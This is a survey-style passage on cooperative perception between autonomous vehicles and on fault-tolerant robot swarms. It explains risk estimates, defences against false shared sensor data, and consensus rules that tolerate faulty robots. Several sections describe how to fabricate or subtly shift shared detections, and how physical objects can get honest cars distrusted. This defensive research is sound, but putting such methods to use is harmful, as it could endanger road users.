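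The risk model starts from a figure of 10% of LiDARs failing over ten years. It assumes that a car with a failed sensor remains trusted for 250 seconds. The probability that a car's LiDAR is faulty but still trusted at a given moment is therefore:

0.1 × 250 seconds / 10 years = 7.9 × 10⁻⁸

Adding failures of software, GPS, cameras and radar raises this to 3.59 × 10⁻⁷. The model then compares two rules for using shared data:

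| Rule | Share of time the car can use shared data | Probability of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted neighbour is enough | 99.99% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At least two trusted neighbours | 95.04% | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Asavisanu and colleagues conclude that accepting a single neighbour is worth the small extra risk. If a million cars each drove for an hour a day, then at a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ the whole fleet would drive on false data for a total of about one minute a day.

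That result depends on finding faulty cars quickly. The 250-second figure comes from a simulation of Berlin in which every vehicle took part, so a faulty car soon met others that could check it. If few cars took part and detection took a day, the risk with a single neighbour would be about 350 times higher, or 6 in a million.

The figure for two or more neighbours is probably far too low, because the model assumes that they fail independently. Fog or GPS jamming can affect every car on a street at once. The model also counts failed components but not the delays and heading errors described above, which occur even when every component works. It leaves out deliberate attacks because data on them is lacking.

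### How close is this to the road?

The American engineering association SAE published a standard for sensor sharing in 2022, and the European standards body ETSI published another in 2023. Both have vehicles send finished detections, which suits the radios' limited capacity.

Data sharing between vehicles is less advanced on the road than in research. Wu and colleagues describe today's autonomous vehicles as working alone, and their dataset involved just three cars and one roadside unit. Many published methods would also need far more bandwidth than current radios provide.

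Early buyers would gain little from sharing data between cars. If 5% of cars share data and four cars have a clear view of a hidden child, the chance that at least one of them can report her is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. At 50% it would be 94%. Mohammadisarab and colleagues found a similar pattern on their simulated motorway, where a car detected over 88% of vehicles within 300 metres when 30% of vehicles shared data, and over 97% when 50% did. Roadside units at busy junctions could help sooner, because one unit can serve every equipped car that passes.

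## Can a vehicle tell when another vehicle sends false data?

Data fabrication means deliberately sending false perception data to other vehicles. The receiving vehicle, called the ego vehicle, can often detect large fabrications by comparing the data with its own sensor readings or with other vehicles' data. Small changes are much harder to detect, as is false data about places that only one vehicle can see.

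A digital signature proves only who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't guarantee that the message is true, because someone who controls a car's software can change the data before the car signs it. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) therefore concludes that existing communication standards can't block fabrication. Secure hardware could verify that the car runs its original software, but the added delay makes it unsuitable for real-time use, according to *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026).

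### Invented, erased and shifted objects

A malicious vehicle can make the ego vehicle detect an object that doesn't exist, miss one that does, or put one in the wrong place. Which methods work depends on what the vehicles share. If they share finished detections, the attacker only has to add a box to its list to make the ego vehicle detect a nonexistent car. Leaving a box out rarely hides a real car, because any honest vehicle that sees the car still reports it.

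Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested each kind of attack in 300 simulated scenarios, with three to five connected vehicles, one of them malicious.

| What the vehicles share | Success in inventing a car | Success in erasing a car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw LiDAR points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Neural features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for an invented car was lenient, because any overlap between the detected box and the intended position counted as a success. But the team also recorded three real cars at a test site and replayed the scenes with false data through Baidu's Apollo software. In one scene, Apollo stopped a turning car for a vehicle that didn't exist. In another, a car pulling out of a parking place detected an approaching vehicle too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

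### Comparing maps of free and occupied space

The same researchers propose a defence called CAD (collaborative anomaly detection), which works as follows:

1. Each vehicle shares a map of free, occupied and unknown areas, similar to the occupancy grids described earlier.
2. The ego vehicle looks for places that one map shows as free and another as occupied. It merges the maps and treats disputed places as unknown, except where its own sensors have a clear view. There it keeps its own reading.
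3. It compares the merged map with the detected objects. A car detected in a free area may be an invention, and an occupied area without a detection may contain an erased object.

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5% with 3% false positives. Its detailed results for the simulated scenarios are lower, at 81% to 84% depending on the attack. The false-positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for cars, because ordinary map errors are large compared with a person. Each map is about 10 KB, so sending ten a second requires 0.8 Mbit/s, slightly more than the 0.7 Mbit/s per link measured in the radio tests in the previous section.

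CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the place in question. In the simulated scenes, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the ego vehicle, but coverage would be lower with fewer connected cars. CAD also can't always tell which vehicle sent the false data. A majority vote can help, but not if malicious vehicles outnumber honest ones.

### Small shifts that pass the checks

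Even when no vehicle sends false data, maps from different vehicles never match perfectly, partly because of the position errors described in the previous section, so CAD has to ignore small conflicts. Zhang, Zhang and Mao set its threshold at about 2.7 square metres. An invented car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 8 square metres of free road, which exceeds the threshold. Shifting a real car's reported position half a metre sideways puts only 0.5 × 4 = 2 square metres of its box on free road, so CAD raises no alarm.

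In May 2026, researchers reported that shifts of at most half a metre per frame can lead to unsafe driving. On simulated recordings, CAD detected 5% to 13% of these attacks. LUCIA and MADE, two defences that compare neural features, detected 4% to 9%. The thresholds were set to allow 5% false alarms, so random guessing would also have caught about 5%. The shift is hard to find in the features because it changes less than 0.04% of the locations in the feature map.

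The shift becomes dangerous when it is repeated in the same direction, because the object then seems to move sideways, like the creeping parked car in an earlier section. In these tests, tracking errors of about 1.4 metres typically grew into errors of 3 to 5 metres in the predicted path.

The researchers then tested how a simulated car reacted to the false data. On 9 of 12 clear roads, it braked for a vehicle that seemed to be moving into its lane and lost 52% of its speed within a second on average. In another test, the false data made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be outside it. In 4 of 10 runs, the car braked so late that the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. In these simulations, only the malicious vehicle shared data with the car, so the car could not check that data against a third vehicle's.

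PoseGuard, the researchers' own defence, examines objects one at a time instead of the whole scene. It selects those that could affect the car's path and checks whether the shared detection differs from the car's own. If so, it compares the features that each vehicle sent for that object. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 58% to 84% of the attacks on simulated recordings and about half of those on real ones. In single-frame tests, a weaker version of the attack still moved the object as intended 42% to 68% of the time, but PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of the attempts.

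### Searching for partners that agree

Other defences look for a group of partners whose data are safe to use. *Among Us* (Fang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes one called ROBOSAC. The ego vehicle detects objects using only its own data. It then picks a few partners at random, detects objects again with their data included, and compares the two results. If the results are similar enough, it uses the one that includes the partners' data. Otherwise it tries another group, and if it runs out of tries, it relies on its own sensors.

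The number of tries it needs is:

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (1 − r)ˢ)

Here r is the share of partners that are malicious, s is the group size and p is the desired chance of finding a group with no malicious members. If 20% of partners are malicious, a group of three has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of containing none. Seven tries then give a 99% chance of finding such a group.

The formula overestimates the chance of success when there are few partners, because it treats each choice of partner as independent. With one malicious vehicle among five partners, only one of the five possible groups of four excludes it. The formula gives nine tries for a 99% chance of finding that group, but the actual chance is 87%, and Fang and colleagues measured 89%.

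Even so, ROBOSAC worked well against the attacks tested, which caused many false detections at once. When one of the car's five partners was malicious, its average precision was 39.7 if it trusted all of them and 77.3 if it used ROBOSAC, compared with 63.5 when driving alone. The method doesn't need an honest majority. When four of the five partners were malicious, it found the honest one after about five tries on average.

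ROBOSAC needs an honest ego vehicle and an estimate of r. *CP-uniGuard* (2025), which presents a later defence, argues that r is usually unknown. Fang and colleagues offer a way to estimate r by starting with all the partners and moving to smaller groups, but they assume that it stays constant. On a road, r can change as partners come and go.

Useful partners also change the result. Suppose a car sees four vehicles by itself and honest partners add six hidden ones. Only four of the ten objects match, so ROBOSAC has to tolerate large differences or it will reject the partners that help most. That tolerance also lets through a single false object. Fang and colleagues warned in 2023 that future attackers might find changes small enough to pass, and the half-metre shifts have since passed.

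### Checking each partner against the ego vehicle

*MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each partner separately. One test checks whether the partner's detections match the ego vehicle's. The other measures how much the partner's features differ from a reconstruction based on the ego vehicle's features.

Testing many partners produces some false alarms by chance. If each test wrongly flags 5% of honest vehicles, one of 20 honest partners will fail on average. MADE limits this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each of m partners, the software calculates a p-value, which is the probability that an honest vehicle would look at least as suspicious. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which:

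k-th smallest p-value ≤ k·q / m

It then flags the k most suspicious partners. With q = 0.05 and 20 partners, it flags a lone suspect only if that vehicle's p-value is 0.0025 or less. Under standard statistical assumptions, no more than about 5% of flagged vehicles should turn out to be honest on average.

*CP-Guard* (2024) samples groups of partners and compares their data with the ego vehicle's, without requiring the share of malicious partners in advance. Its successor, *CP-Guard+* (2025), checks the features directly, so the car doesn't have to run its detector again for every group. All of these methods use the ego vehicle as the reference, so they may reject honest partners if its own LiDAR is tilted or under attack.

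### Building up trust scores

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that doesn't rely on any single vehicle. Vehicles and roadside sensors send their tracked objects to a central computer, with an estimate of what each can currently see. The computer combines the tracks and checks whether each participant reported the objects it should have seen, so a car isn't penalised for missing a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

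MATE keeps a probability distribution over the trustworthiness of each participant and each object. The distribution has two parameters, α for agreement and β for contradiction, and the average trust is:

trust = α / (α + β)

Suppose a new car starts with α = β = 1, which gives a trust of 0.5. After eight agreements and two contradictions, its trust is 9/12, or 0.75. MATE can count contradictions more heavily, so that a car loses trust faster than it gains it. If each contradiction counts three times, this car's trust is only 9/16, or 0.56. In practice, evidence from trusted sources also counts for more. The computer then multiplies the weight of each vehicle's data in its Kalman filter by a factor based on that vehicle's trust.

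In simulated junctions with four participants, MATE identified compromised ones with nearly 90% accuracy and removed 94% of the tracking error that the attacks added. It still needs an honest central computer and, normally, an honest majority, because if three of four participants report the same invented car, the honest one looks wrong. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest giving some participants high initial trust so that they can outweigh the others. The next section covers exactly how many dishonest participants a group can tolerate.

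### Trusting no vehicle

An attacker might also corrupt the ego vehicle's own LiDAR data. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, therefore compare each frame with the last one that their software accepted as clean. Their method is called PRBI (pseudo-random Bayesian inference). It relies on the fact that traffic changes little between frames, and measures the similarity of two frames as:

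similarity = matched objects / (objects in old frame + objects in new frame − matched objects)

If each frame has ten objects and nine match, the similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. In the researchers' tests it was about 0.8 with clean data and rarely above 0.3 during an attack. If it falls below 0.35, PRBI takes these steps:

1. It splits all the vehicles, including the ego vehicle, into two groups and detects objects with each group's data.
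2. It compares both results with the last clean frame. If a group's result is similar enough, every vehicle in that group gets a pass.
3. It calculates η, the share of all vehicle checks so far that were passes, and estimates the number of malicious vehicles as log₂(1/η).
4. It uses the pass records to rank the vehicles by suspicion. In the next frame, it puts the estimated number of malicious vehicles, starting with the most suspicious, in one group and the rest in the other.

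The formula comes from random grouping. If a coin toss decides whether each vehicle joins a group, the chance that the group contains none of the k malicious vehicles is 2⁻ᵏ, so about that share of groups should be clean. If 5 of 20 checks pass, the pass rate η is 0.25 and the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 malicious vehicles.

This is an approximation, but the regrouping corrects it. If the estimate is too low, at least one malicious vehicle remains in the second group, so both groups fail, η falls and the estimate rises. If the estimate is too high, the second group passes and the estimate falls.

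With five vehicles, PRBI needed about 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for CP-Guard's sampling method. ROBOSAC needed 7.1 checks to find as many honest partners as possible, and it needs fewer if the car accepts a smaller group. PRBI found every malicious vehicle, but when 40% of vehicles were malicious, it also wrongly flagged 6% of the honest ones.

According to the paper's summary, PRBI restored precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. In the detailed results, however, these percentages are the share of the lost precision that PRBI recovered. In one test, an attack cut average precision from 80.7 to 17.0, and PRBI raised it to 68.9, or 85% of the original level.

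PRBI needed about 100 frames to settle on an answer with 15 vehicles, and up to 500 with 20. At five frames a second, that is about 20 seconds with 15 vehicles and up to 100 seconds with 20. Until PRBI settles, the car uses data only from vehicles that have passed at least one check.

A more serious weakness is that PRBI depends on a clean first frame. If that frame contains false data, PRBI compares everything that follows with a false reference. Later false data consistent with that reference would raise no alarm, and a group of vehicles sending accurate data might fail the comparison. A car could record its first frame before accepting any outside data, but it would then have to trust its own sensors, which is the assumption PRBI was meant to remove. When Fang and colleagues used the previous frame as the reference in ROBOSAC, the success rate fell from 98% to 85%.

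The alarm threshold also misses attacks that change only a few objects. With ten objects in each frame, the similarity falls below 0.35 only if at least five of them no longer match. Adding one invented pedestrian to an otherwise unchanged scene gives a similarity of 10/11, or 0.91. Yet erasing one pedestrian could be fatal, and the half-metre shifts caused hard braking without changing the rest of the scene. These examples count against Yu and colleagues' argument that an attack that leaves the similarity high has not significantly affected perception.

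| Defence | What has to be honest | Does it need an honest majority? |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | the ego vehicle, or another vehicle that sees the place | not to detect a conflict, but it helps to identify the sender |
| ROBOSAC | the ego vehicle | no |
| MADE, CP-Guard | the ego vehicle | no, since the ego vehicle is the reference |
| MATE | the central computer | usually, unless some participants start with high trust |
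| PRBI | the first frame | no, but at least one vehicle must be honest |

### Honest vehicles under suspicion

Most of these defences treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. Liu and colleagues showed in May 2026 that an attacker can exploit this without sending any data, in an attack they call trust poisoning. They designed physical objects that LiDAR detectors tend to miss from one direction but detect from others. When an honest car misses the object and other honest cars report it, the defence lowers its trust in the first car or excludes that car's data.

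The table shows how often this happened in simulated recordings, using the most effective object for each defence. The MATE figures are based on ten-frame sequences and the others on single frames. The CAD figures count false conflicts at the object.

| Defence | Ordinary car in that place | Special object | Special object, with TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | 12.9% | 87.8% | 28.6% |
| LUCIA | 36.6% | 57.5% | 10.3% |
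| MADE | 9.9% | 52.1% | 9.2% |
| CAD | – | 50.8% | 0.5% |

The 87.8% for MATE is the worst case. With a different detector, MATE flagged the honest car in 42.9% of sequences, compared with 19.7% when an ordinary car stood there. The attacker also needs to know the detector and the defence in detail beforehand. Liu and colleagues built full-size prototypes of two of the objects and confirmed with a real LiDAR that they look different from different sides, but they tested the effect on the defences only in simulation and in real recordings with the objects added.

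ROBOSAC was largely unaffected, because one disputed object barely changes the similarity of a whole scene. For the same reason, it is poor at detecting a single invented object. Liu and colleagues found that, across the defences they studied, reacting more strongly to one inconsistent object can help a defence catch subtle false data, but also makes it easier for an attacker to get a vehicle flagged when its data is accurate.

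TrustReflect, a partial remedy, has each vehicle run the defence's check on its own data first. The vehicle marks any suspicious area as uncertain, and the others leave that area out when they calculate its trust. This reduced the number of successful attacks by 35% to 100%, without retraining any networks. But TrustReflect can't distinguish honest uncertainty from deliberate evasion, so a malicious car could mark an area as uncertain to avoid a penalty. Its false data there would have no effect, but it could leave a real pedestrian out of the data it shares without losing trust.

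### A child only one car can see

Suppose car A can see a child behind a van, but cars B and C can't. If trust poisoning gets A excluded over an unrelated object, B and C lose their only report of the child. Liu and colleagues estimated the general effect of excluding a car by removing the targeted car from every frame, which lowered average precision by 4.8 to 10.6 points. These figures don't show whether the missed objects were parked cars or people in the road.

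Even if B and C still trust A, they can't confirm its report. Their maps show the area behind the van as unknown, so CAD finds no conflict whether the child is real or A invented it. Requiring a second vehicle to confirm the report would reject it in either case. The calculation in the previous section favoured trusting a single neighbour, but it left out deliberate attacks, so it isn't enough to decide whether B and C should accept A's report.

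B could respond to an unconfirmed report by slowing down rather than braking hard. In the earlier example of a planner that weighs delay against risk, slowing was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a collision by more than 3 in 100,000. A report from a car that B trusts fairly little could meet that condition. But a malicious car could then slow traffic by reporting children behind every van. To limit this, B would have to judge A by its record of reports about places that others can check, and trust poisoning can make that record misleading.

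## How many faulty robots can a swarm tolerate?

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by exchanging information with their neighbours, without a leader. If the robots simply average each other's values, one faulty robot can mislead all of them. With better rules, a swarm can tolerate false messages from about a third of its robots, and sometimes from almost half, but only if the robots have enough links to each other. Far fewer broken robots can stop a swarm if they get in the way of the others.

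### How one stuck robot takes over an average

Robots in a swarm often need to agree on a value, such as a direction of travel. In average consensus, each robot repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and its neighbours':

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ is robot i's value, and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. If the links connect the whole swarm, the values move closer together until all the robots agree.

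Suppose five robots measure the temperature of a pond, and each receives values from all the others. Four of them read 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C, and the fifth has a broken sensor that reads 50 °C. At each step, every working robot replaces its value with the average of all five. If the fifth robot does this too, all five agree on 26.4 °C after one step. If its software has frozen and it keeps sending 50, the other four move to 26.4 °C, then to 31.1 °C, and their gap to 50 shrinks by a fifth at each further step. They reach 46.8 °C after ten steps and 49.7 °C after 20. A robot that deliberately sent a false value could bring the group to any other temperature in the same way.

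### Why engineers plan for liars

A Byzantine robot may behave in any way, including telling different neighbours different things. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

Engineers also use this model for malfunctions, because the other robots can't see why a message is false. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Swarm Oracle* that a robot with a dirty sensor looks the same as one that deliberately sends wrong observations, and a robot with broken wheels looks the same as one that deliberately stops. A rule that works against any behaviour also covers malfunctions that nobody predicted.

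### Ignoring the extremes

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a small change to averaging called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). The designers choose F, the number of faulty neighbours that each robot should tolerate. At every step, each robot does the following:

1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. It discards the F highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
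3. It discards the F lowest values below its own in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

With F = 1, the first step for the robots in the pond looks like this:

| Robot's own value | Values it discards | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 50 | 20.5 |
| 20 | 50 and 19 | 21 |
| 21 | 50 and 19 | 21 |
| 22 | 50 and 19 | 21 |

The first robot's estimate then moves towards 21 as well, and the group settles there without identifying the faulty robot. This value is half a degree above the average of the four working sensors because three of the robots also discarded the correct reading of 19.

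W-MSR guarantees that the working robots' values stay within the range of their starting values, but a faulty robot can still influence where in that range they settle. If the fifth robot always sends 22, the group settles at about 21.1 °C, and if it always sends 19, at about 19.9 °C. LeBlanc and colleagues note that in a sparser network of 14 nodes, one misbehaving node could steer the group to any value in the range. This influence does little harm when the working robots' readings are close together, but it can do more when they are far apart.

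### How many links the swarm needs

W-MSR works only if each robot has enough information left after discarding values. LeBlanc and colleagues call a network r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its own group. They prove that (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for W-MSR to reach agreement when no robot has more than F faulty neighbours. Up to F of the 2F + 1 outside neighbours may be faulty, and the rule may discard the values of F honest ones, so at least one honest outside value remains.

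Many links alone don't guarantee agreement. For example, a swarm could consist of two groups of four robots, in which each robot hears the other three in its group and two in the other group. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20. With F = 2, every robot discards both values from the other group, so the two groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty.

A network of n robots can be at most n/2-robust, rounded up. Meeting the condition therefore takes at least 4F + 1 robots, or five for one faulty robot and 13 for three. When every robot can hear every other, the exact limits that follow from the paper's theorems are lower:

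| What the faulty robots can do | Smallest swarm for F faulty robots | For F = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same false value to everyone | 2F + 1 | 7 |
| Tell different robots different things | 3F + 1 | 10 |

Real swarms are rarely so well connected. In a (2F + 1)-robust network, every robot has at least 2F + 1 neighbours, which means at least three even when F = 1. In a sparse swarm, a robot may discard every value it receives, and *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that W-MSR can then fail to converge even when no robot is faulty. Checking whether a network is robust enough is also hard. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method for arbitrary networks, and a swarm of 24 robots has about 141 billion pairs of groups to check.

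Movement helps to some extent, because the network doesn't have to be robust all the time, as long as it becomes robust again within some fixed number of steps. In a simulation, LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half of the links in nine steps out of ten, and the nodes still agreed, but more slowly. If the network never becomes robust enough, part of the swarm may still agree. *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee agreement for some of the robots that follow a leader's signal.

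### A broken robot that holds back the rest

Researchers often assume that swarms are robust because they have robots to spare. Winfield and Nembrini observe in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers make this claim far more often than they support it with evidence.

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the assumption with ten e-pucks, wheeled robots about 7 centimetres across, which had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further away from their neighbours than those in the shade. As a result, the group drifted towards the beacon, provided at least five robots took part.

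A robot that loses all power is just an obstacle, but one whose motors fail while its infrared signals keep working does more harm because the others try to stay close to it. The table shows how long the group took on average to get away.

| Failure | Time to get away |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if the failed robot caused no delay | 328 s |
| One robot, complete failure | 387 s |
| Two robots, complete failure | 453 s |
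| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s, and only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

W-MSR would not help here, because the stranded robot sends no false data. Its signals correctly show where it is.

Bjerknes and Winfield then modelled larger swarms. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to travel to leave a broken robot behind, so its escape time grows in proportion to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds per robot. It also has more robots that could fail during that time. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, a swarm of 10 will have an average of 0.3 failures while escaping from one broken robot, and a swarm of 40 will have about 4.6. The model assumes that a swarm can tolerate 10% of its robots failing, which is four out of 40, so the larger swarm's reliability is only about 50%.

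If robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a swarm could have 70 robots instead of 20 and still be 90% reliable. The experiments covered only ten robots and one behaviour, so the figures for larger swarms are rough. Later work such as *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) accepts the broader conclusion that swarms must actively detect and deal with failing robots.

### Gathering at one point

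A faulty robot can also mislead others by where it stands. *Byzantine Resilience of Robot Gathering under Round-Robin Scheduling* (Frei, Sudo and Wada, 2026) studies robots that must all meet at one point and stay there. The robots have no memory, see every robot's position and move one at a time in a fixed order. Each goes to the spot with the most robots. If several spots tie, it moves to one it isn't already on.

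The order in which robots move can determine whether they meet, as Frei and colleagues show in disproving a claim from 2006. Two working robots stand at one spot and two at another. A faulty fifth robot always joins the pair that is about to move. That pair counts three robots at its own spot and two at the other, so it stays put, and the pairs never meet. This works only if the faulty robot moves twice in every round. If each robot moves only once per round, the second pair sees three robots at the other spot and joins them.

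Frei and colleagues prove that when one robot moves per round, n robots can gather despite f faulty ones if n is at least 4f². A swarm of 36 can therefore tolerate three faulty robots, and a swarm of 100 can tolerate five, though smaller swarms might manage too. The only earlier guarantee for robots moving in turn covered a single faulty robot. If all the robots move at the same time, a different method is proven to work with 3f + 1 robots, or 10 for three faulty ones. It is still unknown whether moving in turn makes gathering that much harder, or whether a better proof or rule would close the gap.

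### Charging for every report

In 2023, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tried to stop faulty robots from sending reports at all. Their robots estimate what share of a black-and-white tiled floor is white. The robots maintain a blockchain, a shared record of which each keeps a copy and which changes only when a majority agree. A program stored in this record, called a smart contract, applies these rules:

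1. Each robot drives around at random, samples the floor once a second and calculates the share of white.
2. It pays 40 tokens to submit its estimate.
3. When the contract has received as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. From the second round on, it first discards any estimate too far from the swarm's current one.
4. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their 40 tokens back and share the payments of the others equally. If it rejects 3 of 16 estimates, the other 13 robots gain about 9 tokens each.
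5. Every robot also receives 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This income lets all of them start, but it soon becomes too rare to pay for regular reports.

A robot that keeps sending bad estimates therefore runs out of tokens. In tests with 24 physical robots on a floor that was 25% white, up to 9 always reported 0% white. The median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas averaging all reports equally would give an error of about 9 points. In simulations of up to 120 robots, with a quarter of them faulty, the median error stayed below 3 points.

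The method depends heavily on how far a robot's estimate may be from the swarm's average before the contract rejects it. Strobel and colleagues give this limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the method, gives it as 10. Only the smaller limit fits the results. If a quarter of the robots report 0% and the rest report 25%, the first average is about 19%, so a 20-point limit would keep accepting the false reports, while a 10-point limit would reject them. But if more than 40% of the robots reported 0%, the honest estimates would be over 10 points from the average, and the contract would reject those too.

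The swarm can also penalize robots that are not faulty. In one long simulation, two such robots sent poor estimates early on, before they had seen much of the floor, and received far fewer tokens than the others.

A blockchain suits sparse swarms better than W-MSR because robots can pass on the record whenever they meet. In the physical arena, each robot in the 24-robot swarm averaged fewer than one link at a time, while W-MSR needs at least three for F = 1.

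Even a cheap single-board computer could run the blockchain. Average processor use rose from 5% to 31%, and memory use reached about 41% after an hour, compared with 25% without the blockchain. In a ten-hour simulation with 120 robots, the blockchain grew to 74 MB and each robot sent about 2 KB a second. The main drawback is that new blocks appear at least 15 seconds apart, so robots can't use the blockchain to avoid collisions.

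### Letting recovered robots back in

Swarm Oracle measures a robot's reputation in tokens. In its main experiment, 12 robots have to agree on the colour of a landmark. A robot deposits a fixed share of its tokens with each report, and its vote counts in proportion to the deposit. The swarm decides once the deposits reach two thirds of the maximum possible. The losing side forfeits its deposits to the majority, which also receives newly created tokens. These reduce the relative standing of robots that didn't vote.

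If the threshold were higher than two-thirds, fewer than a third of the robots could block every decision by staying silent. If it were lower, fewer than a third could form a majority of the voters. With 12 equal robots, eight have to vote. Four liars can then at most tie with four honest robots, but if one of the honest robots makes the same mistake, the false report wins five to three.

In 160 trials with one to four attackers among the 12 physical robots, the swarm never accepted a false proposal. In 400 longer simulations with four attackers, it failed five times, and the attackers ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. When the first agreement was correct, the attackers lost influence and later decisions became faster. The average time per agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7.

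Robots with a poor record can keep voting. If each of the 12 robots started with 100 tokens, every agreement in most of the tests would create 400 new tokens, which the majority would share equally. In a majority of eight, each robot would gain at least 50 tokens, even if it had only 10 left, so a repaired robot can regain influence quickly. But the attackers in the long simulations never stopped attacking, so those results mainly show how the swarm recovers from bad robots.

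Tokens gave less protection against physical interference. Some attackers parked in front of the landmark and blocked other robots' view. These attackers delayed decisions about as much as robots that combined false reports with silence, but lost reputation more slowly.

Unlike in the beacon experiment, a larger swarm can be safer when the robots decide by vote. If each robot has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that at least a third are faulty is about 2.6% for 12 robots and 0.001% for 48. But swarms often consist of identical robots, so one software error could make most of them faulty at once.

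### One robot posing as many

All these limits depend on the swarm being able to count its members. In a Sybil attack, one robot invents many identities and votes with each of them. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues counter this in *A Generic Framework for Byzantine-tolerant Consensus Achievement in Robot Swarms* by giving votes to tokens instead of identities. A robot that splits 100 tokens among 50 false identities still has only 100 tokens' worth of votes. The regular income in the 2023 system would undo this protection if anyone could join, because each false identity would collect its own 20 tokens. Strobel and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the list of robots in advance.

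Zakir and colleagues describe a swarm that robots can join while it is running. A newcomer must contribute a set number of valid estimates before it can vote on which robots to remove. Each voter uses its own private test to list suspects, and the swarm removes any robot on at least half of the lists. Keeping the tests private matters because a robot can evade a known limit by staying just inside it. In the 2023 system, robots that always reported 9 points below the swarm's estimate stayed within the 10-point limit and lowered the estimate.

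In one set of simulations, faulty robots repeatedly joined a swarm of 12 working ones. When newcomers could vote after one valid estimate, they voted out honest robots, and the faulty share of the swarm rose to as much as 100%. When newcomers needed ten valid estimates, the faulty share peaked at up to 80%, then fell below 33% in the last 15 minutes, after the researchers had stopped adding faulty robots.

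New robots also arrived whenever the swarm removed one. Zakir and colleagues say this rule prevents Sybil attacks by limiting how fast identities can enter. In this test, though, two faulty robots arrived for every robot removed, so removals could make the problem worse, and an attacker who could keep supplying new identities would benefit.

### Trust from radio signals

Another defence uses physical evidence that is hard to fake. Strobel and colleagues' robots accept a Wi-Fi connection only if an infrared sensor confirms that the other robot is within about 10 centimetres, which keeps out distant attackers.

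Radio signals can also expose false identities. In 2015, Stephanie Gil and colleagues at MIT used the directions from which Wi-Fi signals arrive as a fingerprint. Signals from one transmitter bounce off the same walls and arrive from the same directions, whatever identity the sender claims, so ten supposed robots with almost the same fingerprint are probably one robot.

A single measurement may be unreliable, but robots can combine many. If each check is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 100 checks is right about 97% of the time. Yemini, Gil and colleagues later proved mathematically that such evidence can let honest robots agree even when there are too many liars for rules like W-MSR to work. But a radio fingerprint, like a digital signature, helps to show only who is transmitting, not whether the message is true.

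### Small robots on indoor floors

LeBlanc and colleagues support W-MSR with proofs and a 14-node simulation, and the gathering result is purely mathematical. Zhao and colleagues did not test their token framework on physical robots. The physical token experiments used at most 24 small robots, in indoor arenas no more than about 2 metres across. Zakir and colleagues ran each of their four physical settings once, with eight robots. Strobel and colleagues could run their ten-hour tests only in simulation because of short battery life. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo co-authored all three studies with physical token experiments, so tests by an independent group would be useful.

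The tiled floor is also an especially easy case because it never changes. Outdoors, an unusual reading may be the most important one. If one robot reaches a fire first, its neighbours would discard its temperature reading under W-MSR, and a token system like the one from 2023 would penalise it as if the report were wrong.
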